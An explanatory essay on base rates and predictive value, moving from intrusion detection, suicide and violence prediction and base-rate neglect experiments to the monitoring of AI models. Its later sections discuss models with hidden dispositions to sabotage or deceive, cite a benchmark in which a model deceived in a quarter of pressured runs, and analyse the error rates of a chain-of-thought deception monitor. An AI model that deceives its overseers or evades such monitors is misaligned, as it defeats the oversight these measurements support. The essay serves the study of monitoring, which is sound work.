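*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies Bayes' rule to events on a computer network instead of people. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. The prevalence is therefore 0.002%, one-fiftieth of the prevalence in the polygraph example.

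With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the detector raises about one false alarm a day. If it catches both of the day's intrusions, two in three alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms are real. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of alarms are real. A security officer could still check all 102, but Axelsson expected the officer to soon stop taking them seriously. Based on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, he thought that people lose faith in an alarm even when half its warnings are real.

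Axelsson described the probabilities he used in his calculation as subjective. In 1999 he doubted whether any detector could reach a false positive rate of one in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions. In the version published in 2000, he compared this requirement with test results for real detectors. Several had false positive rates ten to 1,000 times too high. At his assumed prevalence, between roughly one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would be correct. The best detectors came close to the requirement.

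One weakness of the favourable results is that the largest evaluation, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, used simulated network traffic. The detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new, but their false alarms did not increase correspondingly. Axelsson suspected that this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same between training and testing. He could not check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

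Intrusion detection has one advantage over employee screening in that it can be tested on far more harmless cases. By the rule of three, showing a false positive rate below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. No employer has that many verified loyal employees to test, but Axelsson's small installation would produce 300,000 harmless events in three days. Those events would not be fully independent, however, because they come from the same users and programs.

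### Suicide prediction, where researchers can count the outcomes

The polygraph and intrusion calculations both assume a prevalence. For suicide, researchers can measure the PPV instead, because health systems' records eventually show how many of the flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it.

In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) reviewed models that predict suicidal behaviour and simulated their use across whole populations. The models generally classified patients well overall. For suicide deaths, however, most had a PPV of about 1% or less, according to *Suicide Prediction Modeling*, a summary from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center. The simulations produced very many false positives, and the reviewers advised health care leaders to weigh these limits before adopting the models.

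One large model's results show why the PPV is low. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* fitted a model to health records and depression questionnaires from 65% of a set of visits, then tested it on the other 35%. Its AUROC was 0.851 for attempts and 0.861 for deaths within 90 days. The table gives its results for attempts after visits to mental health specialists. The sensitivities and PPVs are measured, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from the measured error rates.

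| Visits flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 16.8% | 0.9% | 19 | 10.4% |
| Top 5% | 43.7% | 4.8% | 9 | 5.4% |
| Top 10% | 58.3% | 9.7% | 6 | 3.6% |
| Top 25% | 79.2% | 24.8% | 3.2 | 2.0% |
| Top 50% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 1.8 | 1.1% |

These figures imply that an attempt followed about 0.6% of the visits. Deaths were far rarer, at about 27 per 100,000 visits. The model separated deaths from other outcomes at least as well as it separated attempts. The likelihood ratio for deaths in the top 1% was about 23, but *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports a PPV of only 0.62% for deaths in that group. The likelihood ratio would have to be about 3,700 for half of such flags to precede a death.

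The PPV also fell when the researchers moved from specialist clinics to primary care patients with a mental health diagnosis. A flag in the top 1% was somewhat stronger evidence of a coming attempt there, with a likelihood ratio of about 26, but the PPV was lower, at 6.1%, because visits were less than half as likely to be followed by an attempt.

In *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, Carter, Milner and colleagues pooled studies of older questionnaires and rating scales and found a PPV of 5.5% for suicide. This is higher than the PPV in the 90-day figures, but it doesn't show that the scales are better tests, because the patients in those studies may have been at higher risk, or followed for longer, than the outpatients in the 90-day figures.

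Researchers disagree about whether PPVs this low rule out using the models. Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2019), in *Suicide prediction models*, report that critics see no clinical value in the models because both sensitivity and PPV are low. Kessler and colleagues are less critical themselves. They consider existing tools suboptimal and say that any improvement will take further work. The review by Belsher and colleagues also prompted a letter on this point, *Positive Predictive Values and Potential Success of Suicide Prediction Models*, by Simon, Shortreed and Coley (2019) from a research institute of Kaiser Permanente. Kaiser Permanente was one of the health systems for which such models were being developed.

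Whether the models are worth using depends on what a clinic does after a flag. Kessler and colleagues note that many people who die by suicide see a health professional in the year before, so there is often a chance to help. Suppose a clinic telephones the patient after every specialist visit that scores in the top 5%. It will make about 19 calls for each flagged visit that precedes an attempt, compared with about 160 if it calls after every visit, and it will call after more than two-fifths of all the visits that precede an attempt. A call costs little and does little harm to a patient who didn't need it, but the same score would be a poor reason to hold someone in hospital.

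This argument requires evidence that the calls prevent attempts, and a PPV can't provide it. The model's accuracy would make no difference if the calls prevented none. If they prevented one attempt in ten, the clinic would make about 185 calls for each attempt prevented.

"False positive" also means something different in suicide prediction than in a search for spies. An employee either is or isn't a spy on the day of the test, so a loyal employee who fails has been misjudged. A suicide model estimates the chance of a future attempt. If it gives 1,000 patients a 5.4% risk and 54 of them attempt suicide, the estimate was correct for the group, even though 946 flags count as false. Whiting and Fazel, in *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?*, point out that doctors widely use models to estimate individual risk in heart disease and cancer. A 5.4% risk is misleading when someone turns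 it into the label "high risk" and treats the label as a prediction that the event will happen.

### Violence prediction and the choice of cutoff

Pollanen argues that courts make this mistake when they decide whether to detain defendants before trial. In most US jurisdictions, 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before their case ends. At a rate of 3%, a high-risk label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6, and concludes that they may not be able to support confident decisions to detain individuals.

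The likelihood ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8) was measured in the Broward data, which used a broader definition of violent reoffending and had a prevalence of 17.3%. Pollanen applies that ratio to lower prevalences and calculates PPVs of 18% at a prevalence of 5%, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%. These projections assume that COMPAS would identify rare violent felonies before trial as well as it identified the more common outcome in Broward. The likelihood ratios of 2 to 6 for other tools rely largely on published AUROCs, such as a median of 0.68 across 19 instruments, but an AUROC doesn't determine the likelihood ratio at any particular cutoff.

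The likelihood ratio also changes with the cutoff. In the suicide study it rose from 1.8 to 19 as the cutoff moved from the top half of visits to the top 1%, and in the polygraph example it rose from 5 to 51. COMPAS's ratio of 4.3 at one cutoff therefore doesn't rule out a ratio of 32 at another. By contrast, Pollanen proves that recalibrating a tool, which means rescaling its scores without changing their order, cannot improve its likelihood ratios.

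We can roughly estimate how many cases such a flag would miss by assuming that the scores of defendants who go on to a violent arrest and the scores of those who don't form two bell curves of equal width. This assumption works fairly well for the suicide model. Combined with that model's AUROC, it predicts that the top two cutoffs in the table would catch about 19% and 42% of attempts, close to the measured 16.8% and 43.7%. For COMPAS, the Broward error rates place the centres of the two curves about 1.06 standard deviations apart. A cutoff with a likelihood ratio of 32 would then catch only about 0.7% of the violent cases. Among 100,000 defendants with a prevalence of 3%, the tool would flag about 43 people, including about 22 of the 3,000 who go on to a violent arrest. Under the same assumption, a tool with an AUROC of 0.68 would catch about one violent case in a million at that likelihood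 ratio.

Pollanen acknowledges that a cutoff this extreme would flag very few people and miss most of the real cases. Tools like these therefore probably can't flag violent defendants reliably and also catch enough of them to be useful for public safety. Some individual flags may still be reliable. A judge deciding about one defendant needs to know how often the label is right at that defendant's score, however many other cases the tool misses. For the very highest scores, that depends on the far end of the two curves, which a single cutoff doesn't measure.

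The data are also incomplete, because courts can observe reoffending only among the people they release. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the prevalence among all defendants is higher than the recorded rate. Pollanen replies that even doubling the prevalence from 3% to 6% would only lower the required likelihood ratio from 32 to about 16.

At a prevalence of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 4, a high-risk label has a PPV of 11%, so courts would detain nine flagged people for each violent offence prevented, assuming detention prevents it. The 1% of specialist visits that the suicide model ranked as highest risk had almost the same PPV for attempts, 10.4%. A chance of one in nine or ten can justify telephoning a patient but not jailing a defendant. Pollanen explicitly allows for using risk models where nobody loses their liberty.

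An average likelihood ratio can also hide differences between groups. Pollanen models two groups with equal rates of violence, one of them more heavily policed. Heavier policing puts more arrests and other risk factors on the records of people who will not commit a violent offence. In an example with invented figures, the tool flags 62.4% of the violent cases in both groups, but its false positive rate is 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more heavily policed group. At a prevalence of 3%, the PPVs are 64% and 11% respectively. In the Broward data, the measured false positive rate was 4.9% for white defendants and 14.2% for Black defendants, who had more recorded risk factors on average (3.54 against 1.96). That pattern fits the model, but Pollanen doesn't claim that policing caused it. The data record arrests rather than offences, so heavier policing could affect the measured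 outcomes as well as the risk factors.

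## Whose prevalence applies to the case in hand?

Meehl and Rosen complained in 1955 that psychologists rarely knew the base rates they needed. In later experiments, many people made little use of a base rate even when the experimenter gave it to them.

### Experiments on base-rate neglect

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys stopped doctors and medical students in the hallways of four Harvard teaching hospitals and asked them about a test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test has a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely it is that a person who tests positive has the disease, if the doctor knows nothing about that person's symptoms. They did not give the test's sensitivity, but the answer is just under 2% even if the test catches every case. Boumans (2007), in *Battle in the Planning Office*, reports that 11 of the 60 participants answered correctly and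 27 answered 95%. The average answer was 55.9%.

Four years later, David Eddy described a doctor who puts the chance that a patient's breast lump is malignant at 1%, then receives a positive mammogram. If the test has a sensitivity of 79.2% and a specificity of 90.4%, the chance of cancer rises to 7.7%. Eddy put a question of this kind to an informal sample of physicians, and about 95 in 100 estimated roughly 75%. They told him they had assumed the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram was about equal to the chance of a positive mammogram in a patient with cancer.

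The best-known problem of this type is about taxis. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them Green. The witness would also call 17 of the 85 Blue cabs Green. The chance that the cab was Green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977), 36% of participants answered 80%, which was also the median answer, and only about 10% came close to 41%.

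Changing the order of the facts or the colour of the majority didn't help. Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant. To test this, she kept the numbers but changed the story. A pumping station has two motors, one responsible for 85% of past breakdowns and the other for 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time indicates that the second motor was at fault. Asked how likely this was, 39 people gave a median answer of 40%, which is almost exactly right, presumably because a history of breakdowns seems to be a fact about the motor itself. But the effect was not reliable. Across seven problems she reworded to make the two kinds of information seem equally relevant, the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%.

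People also do better when they get counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies, instead of percentages. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a mammography question in this form. Of 10,000 women who attend routine screening, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those 100 have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. To work out how many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer, the reader only has to add 80 and 950. The answer is 80 in 1,030, or 7.8%.

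Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the two formats in 1995. According to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, 22% of their participants answered correctly with probabilities and 48% with frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found a similar gain but much lower scores, 4% with probabilities and 24% with frequencies. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) examines why three-quarters of people still fail with frequencies. Many of the study's participants converted the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation.

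Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argues that researchers have overstated the base rate fallacy, because people almost always give base rates some weight, and how much depends on the task. The difference between the taxi and motor problems fits that view. So does a study by Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Bayes battling baserate neglect in medical diagnosis*, in which medical residents' diagnoses did respond to how common the diseases were. These results show how people use base rates but don't establish which base rate they should use.

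### Cohen's objection

The experimenters counted an answer as wrong if it departed from Bayes' rule with the stated prevalence as the prior. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2012), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that a population frequency has to be the prior for an individual. He imagined a patient whose symptoms fit two equally fatal diseases, A and B, where A is 19 times as common as B. A test that is right 80% of the time for either disease indicates B. If the population figures are the prior, Bayes' rule still makes A more likely, by 19 to 4, or 83%. Cohen thought the patient should take the treatment for B. He thought the frequencies should guide a hospital administrator who wants as many correct treatments as possible, but not a patient who cares about only one case.

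Counting the patients gives a strong reply. Of 10,000 patients with these symptoms, 9,500 have A and 500 have B. The test points to B for 1,900 of those with A and 400 of those with B. Treating all 2,300 for B gives the right treatment to 400 of them, while treating them all for A gives it to 1,900. A patient who knows only the symptoms and the test result has no reason to expect to be one of the 400, so the patient and the administrator should choose the same treatment. A patient who ignores the prevalence also still needs a prior, because an answer of 80% for B is correct only if A and B were equally likely before the test.

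Cohen's objection is stronger when the stated frequency describes the wrong population. In the taxi problem, 85% of the city's cabs are Blue, but the prior should be the Blue share of cabs that have accidents like this one. If each Green cab were three times as likely as each Blue cab to be in a night-time hit-and-run, the prior odds on Green would be 45 to 85 instead of 15 to 85, and the witness's report would make it 68% likely that the cab was Green. The popular answer of 80% would be right only if Green cabs were 5.7 times as dangerous as Blue ones, and the story gives no reason to think they are. But the textbook answer of 41% also assumes, without saying so, that the two companies' cabs are equally dangerous.

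Koehler argues more broadly that few real tasks fit the textbook framework unambiguously. In *A Liberal Challenge to Behavioral Economics*, Stein uses the taxi experiment to argue that researchers shouldn't judge people by a single method of reasoning when more than one is sound. Courts are often reluctant to hear evidence about base rates, ruling it irrelevant. Bar-Hillel considers some of the courts' objections sound and others plain examples of the base-rate fallacy.

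None of this justifies the answer of 95% that 27 people at the Harvard hospitals gave. The experimenters had told them the prevalence and ruled out any other information about the patient, so they had no better population to use.

### One case, many populations

Most cases come with more information than that, and each piece places the case in another population. The prior is the prevalence in one population, which philosophers call the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing it is the reference class problem. Bar-Hillel told 117 people that 80% of the doctoral students in a university's school of social sciences are men and that 70% of the students in the sociology department are women, then asked for the chance that a doctoral student in sociology is a man. The two most common answers were 30% and 80%, and the median was 55%. No answer is uniquely correct, because the two figures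 don't determine what share of the sociology department's doctoral students are men.

A flagged transcript raises the same problem. Suppose it is a coding session from a newly opened account, and the monitor has its usual likelihood ratio of 90 in all three of these invented populations:

| Reference class | Prevalence | Probability that the flag is correct |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 0.01% | 0.9% |
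| Coding sessions | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| Transcripts from new accounts | 0.1% | 8.3% |

The transcript belongs to all three classes, so the obvious solution is to use the prevalence among coding sessions from new accounts. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrow classes contain few cases. If reviewers have checked 1,000 coding sessions from new accounts and found no instance of the behaviour, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the prevalence, which is 30 times the prevalence among all transcripts. The narrowest possible class contains only the flagged transcript, and the test was meant to determine whether its prevalence is 0 or 100%.

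Bar-Hillel suggests a sensible rule for the taxi problem. The share of Blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened can replace the citywide share if it is known, but the citywide share still counts if the local figure is only an estimate. Likewise, a thousand clean sessions are too few to override what reviewers of the transcripts know about coding sessions and new accounts in general, although how much weight to give each is a matter of judgement.

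*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) holds that changing what "probability" means does not avoid the problem, citing Alan Hájek's 2007 argument that the reference class problem arises for every interpretation of probability. A frequency needs a population, whereas a propensity (the tendency of one particular thing to behave in a certain way) and a credence (one person's degree of belief) seem to belong to the individual. On Hájek's view, the question is then which objective facts should constrain a credence. A doctor who says that 1% is only her own degree of belief still has to decide whether to base it on all women, on women of the patient's age or on women with a similar lump.

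Sometimes the choice of class makes no practical difference. In the table, the flag is probably false whichever of the three classes the reviewer uses. But if one class gave 5% and another gave 80%, the reviewer would need to learn more about the transcript before relying on either figure.

### Cases that someone already suspected

Doctors rarely pick patients for testing at random. Balayla (2024), in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, notes that people with symptoms are more likely to have a disease than people without them, so prevalence in the whole population is a poor prior for someone whose symptoms led to the test. Balayla regards the usual division between a patient's history and the test result as somewhat artificial. A symptom, like a laboratory test, has a sensitivity and a false positive rate, and it changes the odds in the same way.

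Suppose the developer in the running example sends the monitor only transcripts that users have complained about. Users complain about 20% of the transcripts that contain the dangerous behaviour and 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million transcripts, they complain about 20 of the 100 that contain the behaviour and about 1,000 of the 999,900 that don't. The prevalence among transcripts with complaints is therefore 20 in 1,020, or about 2%, compared with 0.01% among all transcripts.

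The monitor then flags 18 of the 20 real instances and 10 of the 1,000 harmless transcripts, so 18 of its 28 flags are correct, or 64%. When it is run on every transcript, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The monitor's error rates are the same in both cases. The difference comes from the complaint, which had a likelihood ratio of 200 and so had already excluded almost all the harmless transcripts.

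A reviewer can reach 64% by starting with the prevalence among all transcripts, 0.01%, and multiplying the odds by 200 for the complaint and by 90 for the flag. The reviewer can also start with the 2% prevalence among transcripts with complaints and multiply the odds by 90 alone. But a reviewer who starts with 2% and multiplies the odds by both 90 and 200 counts the complaint twice, and gets odds of 360 to 1, or 99.7%. This mistake is easy to make when one team selects the cases and another interprets the results, because the second team may not realise that every file it receives contains a complaint.

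The same evidence can also be counted twice if the test itself responds to it. If the transcript includes the user's complaint, the monitor may flag it partly because of the angry words. Suppose this raises the false positive rate among harmless transcripts with complaints from 1% to 10%. The monitor would then make 100 false flags instead of 10, and only 18 of its 118 flags (15%) would be correct. The developer therefore needs to measure the monitor's error rates on transcripts with complaints.

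Suspicion raises the prior only as far as it distinguishes real cases from harmless ones. If users complained about 20% of all transcripts regardless of their content, a complaint would leave the prior at 0.01%. The best way to find out how much a suspicion raises the prior is to check a sample of earlier cases selected on the same grounds. Doctors can similarly look up how common a disease is among patients who come in with a particular symptom. Balayla lists this as one of several established approaches, along with clinical judgement and prediction rules, but points out that it only works if someone has already collected the data.

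Balayla's own formula needs no such data. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of the patient's symptoms, takes the natural logarithm of the product and divides by five to get a minimum for the prior. This can't work for rare conditions, because the formula doesn't include the prevalence. For a condition that affects one person in 10,000, a single symptom with a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a minimum of 46%, while Bayes' rule gives about 0.1%.

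Selection for testing may also help explain why the doctors at Harvard did so badly. Boumans points out that evidence-based medicine teaches doctors to order a test only when the patient's prior lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, they should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one they should treat without testing. A prior of one in 1,000 would usually fall below the lower threshold, so the experimenters had asked about a test that a well-trained doctor might never order. With a false positive rate of 5% and perfect sensitivity, 95% would be about right for a patient who had an even chance of being ill before the test. But the experimenters had specified a prior of one in 1,000, so 95% was still wrong, although Boumans's argument makes the mistake easier to understand. Screening programmes, moreover, do test people who have no symptoms.

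Two versions of the mammography question use the same prior of 1% for different populations. In Eddy's version, 1% is the doctor's estimate for a woman who already has a lump, while in the natural-frequency version it is the prevalence among women who attend routine screening. A doctor who applied the screening figure to a woman with a suspicious lump would underestimate her risk, even with correct arithmetic.

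### Users, messages and weeks

The prior also depends on the unit counted, such as users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives initial estimates of how often ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency. For psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of users active in a given week (700 per million) and 0.01% of messages (100 per million).

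Both figures can be right, because affected users need not show signs in every message. If they send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs. A reviewer who wants to know whether one message shows signs of psychosis or mania should start from 0.01%, while someone deciding whether to offer help to a user should start from 0.07%.

The error rates also change with the unit, so we can't conclude that flags on users are seven times as trustworthy as flags on messages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and a typical user sends 50 messages a week. If the errors were independent, the detector would flag at least one message from about 39.5% of unaffected users. Even if it caught every affected user, only about 0.18% of the users it flagged would be affected, compared with a PPV of about 0.9% for single messages at a sensitivity of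 90%, as in the running example. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same users' messages, so fewer unaffected users would receive a flag, but the developer has to measure how many fewer.

Prevalence also depends on the length of the period. If the same people show signs every week, the yearly figure is the same as the weekly one, 0.07%. If different people show them each week and the set of active users stays the same, the yearly figure could reach 3.6%. The weekly estimate isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

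OpenAI's other estimates show that the definition can change along with the unit. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second definition is broader, so dividing one figure by the other doesn't give the share of affected users' messages that contain these indicators. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the company estimated 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages.

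OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to trade precision (PPV) against recall (sensitivity) and accepts some false positives to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI didn't publish the precision or recall behind its estimates. It warned that small differences in measurement could change the reported numbers significantly, and that the estimates might change materially as its methods improve. Anyone who uses 0.07% or 0.01% as a prior is therefore relying on the unpublished accuracy of OpenAI's detection system.

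### The behaviour of a system and its disposition

When the unit is a whole AI model, there are far fewer cases. A developer can estimate how often one model misbehaves by examining a million of its transcripts. But when the question is whether that model has a dangerous disposition, those transcripts all concern one case, and running more copies of the model doesn't add another.

The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose 10,000 models each produce 10,000 transcripts. In one scenario, every model misbehaves in one transcript. In another, a single model misbehaves in all of its transcripts and the others never misbehave. The prevalence by transcript is 0.01% in both scenarios. In the first, every model has a slight tendency to misbehave, so a confirmed instance of misbehaviour would be little help in predicting the model's next transcript. In the second, a confirmed instance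 would identify the one dangerous model.

A disposition is what a model would do under certain conditions, which may not have occurred yet. A model that would sabotage its developer only if it gained access to a certain system could produce a million harmless transcripts without that access. The rate at which a model misbehaves also differs from the probability that it has a disposition to misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived in 25% of its runs under pressure in *AgentDecept*, but this doesn't mean there is a 25% chance that the model is deceptive.

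Nobody has a large population of comparable models in which to count how many have a given dangerous disposition, so the prior has to be a degree of belief. Medicine has a milder version of this difficulty. Boumans quotes the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote in 1980 that a prevalence "represents a belief or opinion", but doctors can follow up patients and correct their opinions.

Earlier models can provide evidence for a prior. If a developer has examined 20 of them and found the disposition in none, the rule of three puts the disposition's rate below about 15%. That limit assumes the 20 models are independent trials, but developers reuse data and methods from one model to the next. It also assumes the examinations would have found the disposition if it was there. Someone still has to decide whether the right reference class is the developer's own models, all models of a similar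 size or only those trained in the same way.

How a model was made can also affect the prior. If its training rewarded it for hiding mistakes, that is a reason to raise the prior for deception, but it doesn't establish by how much. Models that researchers deliberately trained to deceive, such as the 13 that Cooney and colleagues tested, show that training can produce deception. They don't show how often it arises by accident, because the researchers decided how many deceptive models to make.

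Someone unconvinced by all these arguments may want to treat the possibilities as equally likely, but the prior then depends on how one divides them. With two possibilities, "dangerous" and "harmless", the prior for danger is 50%. Splitting "dangerous" into "dangerous to users" and "dangerous to the developer" raises it to 67%, although nothing about the model has changed.

Bayes' rule doesn't remove this arbitrariness. Suppose a test of whole models has a likelihood ratio of 90 and gives a positive result. Someone with a prior of 0.1% should now put the chance that the model has the disposition at 8.3%, and someone with a prior of 10% should put it at 91%. Both have updated correctly, but their odds still differ by a factor of 111, as they did before the test.

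The likelihood ratio is less a matter of opinion than the prior, although measuring it for dispositions requires models known to have them, and researchers mostly have to make those themselves. If people accept the ratio, a tester can report the prior above which a positive result would make the disposition more likely than not. For a ratio of 90, it is about 1.1%. People who disagree about the prior then only need to argue about whether it is above or below that figure.

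## How can prevalence be estimated with an imperfect test?

Using prevalence as a prior requires an estimate of it, and often the only test practical to run on every case is the one whose positives are in doubt. Using the flag rate, the share of cases the test flags, as the estimate can greatly overstate prevalence when the behaviour is rare. The monitor in the running example flags 1.01% of transcripts, although only 0.01% contain the behaviour.

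When the behaviour is common, the flag rate underestimates prevalence because missed instances outnumber false flags. If half the transcripts contained the behaviour, the monitor would flag only 45.5% of all transcripts. The two kinds of error cancel out only when prevalence is 9.1%.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the formula for the flag rate, which is also the denominator of Bayes' rule:

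flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives:

flag rate = false positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If the behaviour never occurred, the flag rate would equal the false positive rate. Each real instance that replaces a harmless case then raises the chance of a flag from the false positive rate to the sensitivity. Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

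prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the monitor, the estimated prevalence is (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.01%, which matches the true prevalence. The denominator is the measure that Peirce proposed in 1884, now usually called Youden's J. If it is zero, the test flags real and harmless cases equally often, so the flag rate can't be used to estimate prevalence.

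### Standard errors and negative estimates

The correction worked perfectly because the flag rate and both error rates were exact. In practice all three are estimates. If only the flag rate is uncertain, because it comes from a sample of n cases, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is:

standard error = √[flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n] / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For a million transcripts, the standard error of the estimate is 0.011%, slightly more than the prevalence itself. The monitor makes about 10,000 false flags per million transcripts, and that number varies by chance by about 100 from one million to the next. Because this variation is larger than the 90 true flags, the total number of flags can't reliably show whether any of them are true.

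The error rates add uncertainty of their own. Suppose the developer measured sensitivity on m verified real instances and the false positive rate on r verified harmless cases. With F for the flag rate, P for the prevalence, S for sensitivity and E for the false positive rate, Rogan and Gladen's formula for the squared standard error is:

[F(1 − F)/n + P² × S(1 − S)/m + (1 − P)² × E(1 − E)/r] / (S − E)²

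When the behaviour is rare, P² is tiny and (1 − P)² is almost 1, so uncertainty about sensitivity has little effect on the estimate, while uncertainty about the false positive rate carries through almost undiminished. With 33,000 verified harmless transcripts, the last term alone gives a standard error of 0.06%, six times the prevalence. Testing ten million transcripts and using another ten million verified harmless ones would reduce the standard error to 0.005%, still half the prevalence.

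In an East African survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the squared standard error comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the test had flagged none of them and −1.0% if it had flagged two.

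An estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is lower than the assumed false positive rate. This can happen by chance: even if the developer knew the monitor's error rates exactly, about 19% of samples of a million transcripts would give a negative estimate. It can also happen because the assumed false positive rate is wrong for the population. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless transcripts in deployment instead of the 1% measured beforehand, the estimated prevalence would be −0.10%. An equal error in the other direction is harder to notice. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless transcripts, the estimate would be 0.12%, which looks reasonable but is 12 times too high.

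Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. Flor, Weiß and colleagues compared methods on nearly a million simulated data sets in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020). The traditional 95% confidence intervals contained the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time. A newer interval by Lang and Reiczigel and a Bayesian method both reached the intended coverage, and the Bayesian method cannot produce a negative estimate. However, the simulated prevalences were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so few of the data sets had a low prevalence.

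### The deception monitor in the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for deception. On a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses by the model o3 and about 2.1% of those by its successor, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also tested the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated its precision (PPV) at 81% and its recall (sensitivity) at 84%.

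The 81% precision depends on how much of the internal dataset was deceptive, which OpenAI doesn't state, so it doesn't show that 81% of the flags in real use were correct. OpenAI also doesn't give the false positive rate that the Rogan-Gladen estimator needs.

If a monitor flags deceptive responses more often than honest ones, its false positive rate can't be higher than its flag rate. The monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, so its false positive rate on them was at most 2.1%. If it was exactly 2.1%, every flag was false and none of the responses were deceptive. If it was zero, every flag was correct, and dividing 2.1% by the monitor's recall of 84% gives a prevalence of 2.5%. The prevalence of deception could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 2.5%, assuming that the 84% recall carries over to real use. If recall in real use was only 42%, the upper limit would be 5%.

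The same limit implies that at most 9.6% of the internal dataset can have been deceptive, if the monitor's false positive rate was the same there as in real use. If half of the dataset had been deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false positive rate of 19.7%. The monitor would then have flagged at least 19.7% of responses in real use, more than nine times the share it flagged for gpt-5-thinking. If more than 9.6% of the dataset was deceptive, the monitor must have wrongly flagged honest responses more often there than in real use, perhaps because the dataset contained honest responses that were harder to classify.

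The figures in the next table are calculated from an assumed share of deceptive cases in the internal dataset, not measured. Each of three possible shares implies a false positive rate, which is applied to both models along with the recall of 84%.

| Assumed deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false positive rate | Prevalence, gpt-5-thinking | PPV, gpt-5-thinking | Prevalence, o3 | PPV, o3 |
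|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 2.3% | 91% | 5.5% | 96% |
| 5% | 1.04% | 1.3% | 51% | 4.5% | 79% |
| 9% | 1.95% | 0.2% | 7% | 3.5% | 61% |

If 5% of the dataset was deceptive, about half the flags on gpt-5-thinking were correct, compared with 79% of those on o3. The flag rate fell by 56% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, but the corrected prevalence fell by 72%, because the false flags barely changed.

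If the monitor has the same error rates on both models, the difference between their rates of deception is much more certain than either rate. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes the false positive rate from the numerator, so o3's rate is 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points higher whichever permitted false positive rate is correct. But if the error rates can differ between models, we can't tell which model deceives more often. The monitor might have wrongly flagged 4.8% of o3's responses when none were deceptive, and made no false flags on gpt-5-thinking.

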